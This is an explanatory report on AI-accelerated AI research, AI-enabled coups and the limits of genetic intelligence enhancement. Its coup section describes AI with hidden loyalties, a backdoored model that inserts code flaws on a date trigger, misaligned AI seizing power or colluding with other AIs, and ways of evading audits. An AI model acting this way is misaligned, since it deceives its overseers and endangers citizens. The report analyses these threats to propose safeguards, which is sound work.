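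A model that fails half the time needs a lot of supervision, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore can't show whether the best models have been improving faster since then.

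OpenAI's records of its own research give a much lower figure. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, notes that OpenAI's models finished tasks of under 15 minutes without human help only 86% of the time. The 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July alone was similar. From the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Naam would have expected a horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He admits that the tasks differ. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's tasks depend on years of company code and recent conversations with colleagues. But real research depends on that context, so OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how close its models are to working alone.

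Other figures measure how much companies use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites that report's findings that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold, though this does not mean each person does eight times as much research. Spending on AI has risen even faster. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

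A better indicator is whether AI makes good research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. In September, Anthropic published a measure of who does its AI research. Claude "led" 26% of the work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a weakness. Naam points out that in the same data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

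### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips. Their test is whether the product of three quantities exceeds one.

The first is the return to research, which equals λ/β in the growth model. They estimate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. If AI did all the research and effort grew in step with software, this ratio would put the loop on the borderline in the middle column of the table.

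The second is how much capability rises as software improves. Based on the historical relationship between computing power and scores on Epoch's index, doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points.

The third is how much each extra point raises research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The loop requires research effort to double whenever software efficiency doubles, and they calculate that this would take a gain of at least 15% per point. As a rough check, they note that the best Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025 and their calculation, and that Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive by using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

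The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even with that figure, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. But the 9% is an average over a period in which early models barely helped, so the latest points are probably worth more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall that large would mean that AI had so far made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range overlaps with the 1.4 to 2 found in METR's own survey of technical workers. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust people's estimates of their own productivity.

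Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks persistence and the many easy improvements still to be found could produce the same jump in AI research. The comparison is weakest on verification, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing whether a new training method works on the largest models requires training one.

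### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Naam also wrote in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, and Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration by then. In November METR published newer evidence from staff who had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to figures on training runs and computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with researchers.

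Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that AI progress has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

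If that is right, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so compute accounted for more than half of earlier progress. If Anthropic was typical and its compute kept growing at the same rate, its software would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

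This still doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A one-time doubling of every researcher's productivity would move progress to a faster steady pace, while a self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace. One year of data can hardly distinguish the two. The rise in published estimates isn't good evidence of continued acceleration either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation of Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from that of Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR, all within about six weeks. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes unreleased models.

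METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, individuals can speed up more than the company does, and a gap between 12 and 2 is about what one would expect if employees had to wait for chips or for other people's decisions.

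METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

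In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines software and chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a paper on the subject. In its tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported.

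After METR's report, thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano once expected a takeoff gradual enough that no single project would pull far ahead. These forecasts rely heavily on the scores of one company's last few models, and those scores would look much the same at the start of an intelligence explosion as during a temporary speedup.

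## How could advanced AI put power in few hands?

Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could concentrate power by replacing the people whom rulers depend on. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to collect taxes, staff ministries and guard prisons, so he has to keep enough of them on his side. Tom Davidson, who studies AI strategy at Forethought, gives the example of Ghana in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A military government there became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because it couldn't run the country well without everyone else's cooperation.

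Soldiers and officials can also refuse illegal orders. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to recruit American soldiers for a coup would hardly be able to start the conversation, because the soldiers are so committed to democracy and the law. AI that only helps people do their jobs leaves this check in place, because a leader still needs those people. But once AI and robots can do the whole job, a leader could order robots to put down a protest and use AI to replace anyone who went on strike over it.

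### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things that would make coups easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI with concealed loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. It considers AI that beats the top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

A leader might openly demand a loyal AI workforce. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots might carry out an illegal order. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive. Most leaders would like subordinates who do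 as they are told, and today's weapons don't check whether an order is legal either, because that is the job of the people who use them. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would clearly violate the intention of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

An AI with a concealed loyalty would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, because that person might direct the AI workers that build the next generation of models. If few people reviewed the work, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the company sells to the government. Researchers at Anthropic have shown a crude version of hidden behaviour in a model that wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted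 flaws when it was 2024. In 2025 Davidson thought models were still too unsophisticated to hide an agenda from thorough testing.

Exclusive access to the best AI systems could arise because one company pulls ahead of the others, or because a few people inside a company keep its best systems for themselves. The second could happen even if the company has no lead over its competitors. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release the most dangerous capabilities. An executive might demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of these capabilities, perhaps arguing that it would make him more productive. Hundreds of researchers now need the newest model to do their work, but if AI did that work, they would no longer have a reason to use the model. Davidson estimates that a company could run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level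 AI. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of the chips would then have the equivalent of a million talented people working out how to gain power.

These advisers might be better at some tasks than others. Davidson was surprised by studies that found AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans. He expects AI to become good at strategic planning later, because developers can't easily train an AI by having it try political plans and see whether they work.

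### How a small group could take control

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. The plotters often controlled only a small part of the army. Davidson takes his explanation from Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers don't want to fight one another and therefore side with whoever they expect to win, so a minority can succeed if everyone else believes it already has. A coup using an automated army wouldn't require all of the systems to be disloyal either. In Davidson's example, 10% of the systems obey the plotter and the other 90% do nothing in response to a constitutional crisis. The plotter might control that 10% officially, through a concealed loyalty, or because he has much better hacking tools than the systems' defenders.

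A company or an official could also build a separate military force. This has been very hard to do in secret because it takes many workers and a long time, and some of the workers would talk. If AI designed the weapons and robots manufactured them, hardly anyone would need to know. Forethought imagines a company that has automated its own research and then a large part of industry. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive switches the factories to making weapons. To do this, the company would need exclusive access to very advanced AI, since its weapons would have to defeat the state's.

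In the third route, an elected leader gradually removes democratic checks. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power. He also cites Hungary under Viktor Orbán in the 2010s. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers selectively against opponents. AI officials loyal to him wouldn't resign or talk to journalists. If he alone had the best AI, he would also get better advice on elections and legal loopholes than his opponents.

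This route needs the least advanced technology. Davidson thinks current systems could do much of the necessary surveillance and censorship, though they could not give one person complete control. States practised mass surveillance long before AI, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces its cost and the labour it requires.

Countries that are already autocratic are probably at greater risk than democracies. Davidson thinks the leaders of China and Russia have completed at least half of the steps, and he sometimes feels hopeless when he thinks about how to prevent the rest. Senior officials in these countries could resist, because they would also lose their influence. China's generals and top party members currently share some power with Xi Jinping because he needs them, so they have a strong reason to oppose an army he could run without them.

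### How this compares with a takeover by AI

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might seize power for itself. If it already controlled a large part of the military or a privately built force, it could do so in much the same way as a human plotter using AI-operated weapons.

The earlier steps toward seizing power differ more between a person and an AI. A person can hold office, found companies and order military equipment, and can push through a risky deployment because he expects to benefit. An AI without human allies would struggle to do any of this. Because it can't become president, gradually removing democratic checks would at most make it easier for the AI to seize power by other means.

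An AI might find other AIs to cooperate with more easily than a human would. If one company's training methods accidentally produce a misaligned AI, another company with similar methods has probably produced one too, and the two might work together. An executive who corrupts his own company's models has no reason to expect that someone has done the same at a rival company. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that a secretly loyal AI could still make a deal with a misaligned one, and Davidson agreed.

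Davidson expects that developers will be able to give AI hidden loyalties before AI can hide goals that it acquired by accident. A company could put a million AI researchers to work on concealing a loyalty, while an accidentally misaligned AI would have to figure out by itself how to pass every test.

Anyone who seizes power through AI also makes an AI takeover easier. The coup leader has to give the AI control of weapons and institutions, and can't easily have people supervise it, since most people would oppose the coup. Forethought accepts that the AI might remove the leader after the coup succeeded. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that it was obedient, but it might also be keeping a human ruler only while one was useful.

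Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that this danger would deter company executives. An executive who gave an AI a concealed loyalty should wonder whether it was also concealing something from him. Even a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover seems like a bad gamble for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have private tests that it had never trained the AI to pass. And if the company was already willing to sell the AI widely, adding a loyalty to the executive might not increase the danger much. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to deploy the AI faster than planned, to stop rival companies from supplying half the military, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this. The deterrent therefore works best on executives who already worry about misalignment, who are presumably the more cautious ones.

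### Losing power without a seizure

People could also lose power without any person or AI attempting a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how they could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each.

Davidson also thinks the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because a country with an educated and free population had an advantage over its competitors. If AI did the work, a country could be competitive without such a population. Governments that rely on revenue from oil or minerals are often less accountable than governments that tax their citizens, and the same might become true of a government that got most of its money from a few AI companies. Forethought says this would make coups easier, but it could weaken citizens even without a coup, because although they could still vote, a strike would no longer cost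 the government much.

Each step could look reasonable at the time. One ministry saves money by automating its benefits office, and then another does the same. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes short-sighted policy as one way people could gradually lose power.

It is less clear that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't enough to show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that a convincing account must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. After a successful coup, they fail because one person controls the robots and no longer needs anyone's cooperation. In a gradual decline, voters and courts would have years to respond, so anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why they wouldn't. But most safeguards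 against coups would do little to stop a gradual decline, because there might never be an illegal order for an AI to refuse.

### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

In July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Ignoring AI, he would have put the risk of a coup at about 2%, based on existing political trends. The Cognitive Revolution podcast republished the interview with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*.

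The increase from 2% to 10% rests on three judgements: AI will keep improving quickly and probably speed up, the United States has little interest in regulating AI companies, and its institutions are constraining the president poorly. The figure doesn't come from a model, and it can't be derived from the historical record, because most coups happened in countries with weaker democracies and none involved an army without human soldiers.

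Davidson's 10% over 30 years averages about 0.35% a year, but he thinks the risk will rise as AI takes over important work. He thinks it could later fall to almost nothing if the AI systems that run the government and the military reliably protect the balance of power. Asked about the next five years, he gave no number. He said he would see no risk in so short a time except for the possibility that AI automates AI research and progress suddenly accelerates.

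METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes his first judgement seem more plausible than it did in 2025. It is not evidence about the other two judgements, or about whether anyone would attempt a coup. The estimate is best read as one well-informed person's view that the risk is several times higher with AI than without it.

### Objections

Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. One answer is that their AI won't be good enough if the plotter has exclusive access to the best systems. But the leading companies' released models are close in capability, so this answer would be convincing only if a company pulled much further ahead or kept much better models to itself. Davidson has a better answer for a head of state with openly loyal robots. The opposition might have equally good AI, but it couldn't install it on government-owned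 robots or use it to exercise a ministry's legal powers.

Physical limits hinder some routes more than others. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 with mass production, but these robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Military automation is also at an early stage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a September 2025 report that Ukrainian forces routinely used software that let groups of drones coordinate strikes with limited human oversight. An analyst noted that this fell short of a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones move together autonomously. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) identified no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

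A private force would have to overcome all these limits, but a president might not have to. Davidson thinks drones not much better than today's could be enough if the president supported the coup and pressured the military not to intervene. An elected leader who instead removes democratic checks one at a time needs very little hardware.

The armed forces would also try to protect themselves. They already look for foreign spies and would test any AI they bought. Davidson points out that an automated military would consist of hundreds of systems, many of them specialised, and that contractors would review the designs. He doesn't know whether one company could keep hidden control over all of them. Its executives would also risk being exposed years later if someone tested an old model with a better method. A head of state who openly claims that the robots should obey him has no secret to keep.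 Officers and legislators could still stop him while the military was deciding what to buy, but war or the threat of war might rush that decision.

Wide access to capable models would help the opponents of a coup. With open-weight models only months behind the leading models, no group is likely to have a monopoly on good political advice. But downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run a million copies of it, or authority over an army. Wide access also helps terrorists and other small groups, although *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* found no sign in 2025 that AI let such groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that the safety of either concentrated or widespread access depends on whether institutions can hold the users to account.

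These objections are strongest against a coup by a company. They do little to weaken the case for worrying about heads of state, because they already have legal authority, soldiers and a plausible claim to obedience.

### Safeguards

Forethought proposes measures for each of the three risk factors:

| Safeguard | What it would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that make AI obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Illegal orders from a leader who controls the AI officially | The law may be unclear or disputed in a crisis |
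| Independent audits of models and their training | Concealed loyalties | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit |
| Security that also restricts senior executives | Secret changes to models, and use of versions without safeguards | It slows down research |
| Shared access to the best systems | One group's advantage in strategy or hacking | Some capabilities are too dangerous to share widely |
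| Divided control of military AI | One person's command of enough force for a coup | Several approvals take time in a war |

Developers would write rules against helping with a coup into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. A rule to obey the law is not enough, because some preparations for a coup might be legal, so Forethought wants separate rules, including one against helping anyone insert a concealed loyalty into a model. A model might also fail to recognise a coup if each user asked for only a small, innocent-looking part of the work. Companies would therefore have to keep records and look for patterns across many conversations.

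An audit for concealed loyalties would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. In mid-2025 Davidson knew of no outside organisation that did such audits. He expected demand for them, because no military wants to buy weapons that might obey someone else.

How widely to share access depends on the capability. Forethought would usually let the public use AI that gives strategic advice, so that all political parties have it. It would give new hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems, so that they can repair weaknesses before anyone else finds them. It would keep tools for developing weapons restricted, but have several government bodies oversee their use.

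A military that uses AI could keep the existing chain of command, with many officers who each control a small group of robots. A general who wanted to use all the robots would then still have to persuade his subordinates, which would preserve some of the existing check on his power. Alternatively, any order to a large group of robots could require approval from several people. Forethought also suggests buying from several suppliers, but this helps only if they don't all design their systems with the same company's AI. More speculatively, it suggests prohibiting autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leaving any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

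A leader determined to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that he couldn't remove all of them alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a company's AI supply contract on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access or their vote. This reply is more convincing when the leader is a company executive than when he is a president who can threaten the company. Leaders who fear a coup by their opponents might also put their own allies in charge of AI, which would concentrate control further.

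Forethought also replies that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards could prevent those attempts even if a more determined person could get around them. Most leaders don't know whether they or a rival would end up in control, which gives them some reason to agree on limits in advance. Forethought recommends against merging AI development into a single government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check it.

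## How fast and how costly is genetic enhancement?

People with genetically enhanced intelligence would have to grow up before a government could employ them, whereas it could use AI officials as soon as a company sold them. Parents can already pay companies to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but the likely gain is a few IQ points, well short of the 30 to 50 that would count as strong amplification. Researchers have proposed methods that might add 30 points or more, but they require steps that nobody has yet made to work safely in people.

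### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo to implant on the basis of its genome. It adds a genetic test to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in five steps:

1. Fertilisation. A woman takes hormones for several weeks, and doctors then collect her eggs in a minor operation and fertilise them in a laboratory. A typical cycle produces three to eight viable embryos.
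2. Sequencing. Technicians take about five to ten cells from the part of each embryo that would become the placenta, and read their DNA.
3. Scoring. Software calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
4. Ranking. The parents compare the scores, often for several diseases as well as for intelligence, and choose an embryo.
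5. Implantation. A doctor transfers the chosen embryo to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, the parents can try the next embryo on the list.

The weights in the score come from studies that compare the DNA of several hundred thousand people with their results on cognitive tests. If one variant adds 0.2 IQ points per copy and another subtracts 0.1, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.3 points for the pair. The software adds the effects of thousands of other variants in the same way.

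The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

gain = E[max of n] · 15 · r/√2 IQ points

where n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. E[max of n] is how far the best of n random draws lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The √2 is there because siblings resemble each other, so the score varies only half as much (measured as variance) among one couple's embryos as in the whole population.

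With ten embryos, E[max of n] is 1.54. If the score explains 12% of the variance in IQ, then r² = 0.12 and r = 0.346, so the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.346/1.414, or about 5.7 points. Other values give:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 16.8 |

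Extra embryos soon stop helping much. A thousand embryos give about twice the gain of ten, and with the score that explains 12% of the variance, a couple would need more than a quadrillion embryos to gain 30 points. Better scores help more, but the gain rises with the square root of the variance explained, so doubling the gain takes a score that explains four times as much.

### What reduces the gain

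Polygenic scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. A variant that happens to be common in families that give their children a good education will help predict test results in the general population, but it won't help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that existing scores explain up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. According to a summary of the same study, about half of the predictive power comes from differences between families. Halving the 12% in the example to 6% would reduce the gain from 5.7 points to 4.0.

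Many embryos also never become children. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a Californian couple who got eight embryos with normal chromosomes from three IVF cycles. Only three of the eight were free of the father's variant for a nerve disease. A couple in that position has few embryos left to rank by intelligence.

Failed pregnancies reduce the gain further. If doctors transfer embryos in order of score until one results in a birth, the child comes from the highest-scoring embryo that could result in a birth. If four out of ten embryos could, E[max of n] falls from 1.54 to 1.03, and the gain falls from 5.7 points to 3.8. Accounting for the weaker prediction between siblings as well reduces the gain to about 2.7 points.

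These figures are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) describes a favourable case in which average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. It assumes that the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything heritable. The child's IQ would then probably lie between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

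The same researchers tested the method on 28 real families with about ten grown children each. They used height, which genetic scores predict far better than they predict intelligence. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in seven families, when chance would have produced about three. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

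### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of the gain from embryo selection range from 3 to more than 11 IQ points, mostly because they assume polygenic scores that explain different shares of the variance in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated what selection could achieve if scientists understood the genetics well. They assumed that the differences a test could predict among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to a score that explains half of the variance. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used evidence that common variants account for at least a third of the variance. Karavani and colleagues used an existing score and simulated the embryos of 500 couples by recombining the genomes of real people.

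A large study of siblings found that common genetic variants explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that polygenic scores of the current type therefore cannot explain more than 14%, even with more data. The published scores he considered explained 4.9%.

Herasight claims the largest IQ gain of any product on sale. Scott Alexander's blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the company's estimates as six points with five embryos and six to nine points overall. A gain of six points from five embryos requires a score that explains about 24% of the variance in IQ, according to the formula.

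| Estimate | Embryos | Variance explained | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 50%, assumed | 11.5 |
| Branwen | 10 | 33%, upper bound | 9 |
| Gusev | 10 | 14%, upper bound | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | 4.3%, measured | 3 |
| Herasight | 5 | 24%, implied | 6 |

Measurement error could explain part of the gap between Gusev and Herasight. Short intelligence tests are noisy, so a genetic score correlates better with a person's underlying ability than with one test result. If only 60% of the variance in test results reflects real differences, a correlation of 0.37 with the test becomes 0.37/√0.6, or 0.48, with ability. That is enough to gain six IQ points from choosing the best of five embryos. But 0.37 is the correlation at Gusev's ceiling, so this explanation implies that Herasight's score already predicts about as well as any score based on common variants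 could.

Herasight's figures need more independent checking. Alexander is inclined to trust the company because Alex Young, a widely cited expert on how scores can mislead, endorses its research. But Young had been working with Herasight, and Alexander also discloses a conflict of interest. He notes that every company's scores work best for people of European descent, since most of the available genetic data comes from them.

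The best test would be to follow selected children into adulthood, which nobody has been able to do yet. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score in 2021, so that child will turn 20 in about 2040. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says the practice is still experimental and most of its data come from models. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies have warned it isn't ready for use in clinics. Until better evidence arrives, a gain of two to four IQ points for a typical couple seems a reasonable guess. For comparison, Gusev points out that one person's scores on the same IQ test taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

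### Stronger methods

Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected very large changes if scientists learned to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Eggs grown this way would remove the limit on the number of embryos, which is why Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls them a priority in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. But more embryos aren't enough by themselves, since even 1,000 embryos and a very good score give about 17 points in the table of gains. With a score that explained half of the variance, a couple would need nearly 20,000 embryos to gain 30 points.

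Iterated embryo selection would use the same technique to select over several generations in a laboratory. Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. If every round added 5.7 points and took six months, six rounds would add 34 points in three years, whereas six ordinary human generations take well over a century. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation left to select from.

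The technicians would also have to bring in new couples to avoid inbreeding. After three rounds combining eight people's DNA, each founder would contribute only about an eighth of the child's genome. Most people who go through IVF want a child of their own, so this might deter parents more than it would a government.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for strong amplification of human intelligence because he thinks present-day humans can't make advanced AI safe, describes two further methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. One, iterated meiotic selection, would skip the embryos and repeat only the cell division that shuffles DNA when eggs and sperm form. He thinks a laboratory that had mastered this could produce an extreme genome in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

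Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from individually chosen chromosomes. The best of ten embryos has some good chromosomes and some bad ones. If a laboratory could instead choose the best of ten versions of each of the 23 pairs separately, and all pairs mattered equally, the gain would be √23, or about 4.8, times as large as from embryo selection. Each pair would vary only 1/√23 times as much as the whole genome, but the laboratory would make 23 choices. With the 12% score, the gain would rise from 5.7 to 27 points in a single round. The obstacle is getting the chosen chromosomes into one healthy cell.

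Polygenic editing would change many variants directly. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher et al., 2025) calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and several other illnesses, and predicted that this would become feasible within three decades. Intelligence would be harder to increase, because a single common variant changes IQ by perhaps half a point at most. Adding 30 points would take at least 60 edits and probably several hundred.

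Editing, unlike selection, also requires knowing which variants affect a trait. A variant in a polygenic score may have no effect itself and only sit near one that does. This hardly matters when parents choose between embryos, because neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. The risk of harm also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing harmful damage elsewhere in the genome, 100 edits would have a 63% chance of causing at least one such change.

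A laboratory could avoid many of these errors by editing stem cells, sequencing them, and keeping only those with the correct edits. It would then have to turn a cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo, a step that also holds up the other strong methods. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that determine which genes are active early in life, and a cell with the wrong marks doesn't develop normally. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck. He suggests that some methods might avoid this problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the correct marks.

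### Would a strong method give the predicted IQ?

Benson-Tilsen considers the problem of knowing which genome to aim for "already solved well enough". He reasons that if a polygenic score explains 12% of the variance in IQ, raising the score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. With Gusev's figure of 4.9% for existing scores, the same change would raise IQ by about 33 points, which would still count as strong amplification.

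Both figures depend on the assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a hundred billion scores at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, so probably nobody has ever scored 10 above it. At such extremes, the variants might interact, or cause health problems that are too slight to notice in ordinary people.

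Alexander argues that side effects are not a strong objection to selection, which only picks from natural variation. Variants linked to higher IQ also slightly raise the risk of anorexia, for example, but parents of a naturally gifted child don't regard her as damaged. This argument is convincing for choosing the best of five siblings, but much less so for a genome unlike any that has existed, whose side effects would be discovered in the first children to have it.

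### Companies that want to edit embryos

Germline editing makes inheritable changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. The companies now working on it say they want to prevent disease. Three American startups have considered pregnancies involving germline editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive (Undark, 2026). Preventive, in San Francisco, announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between the founders, and she started Origin Genomics in New York.

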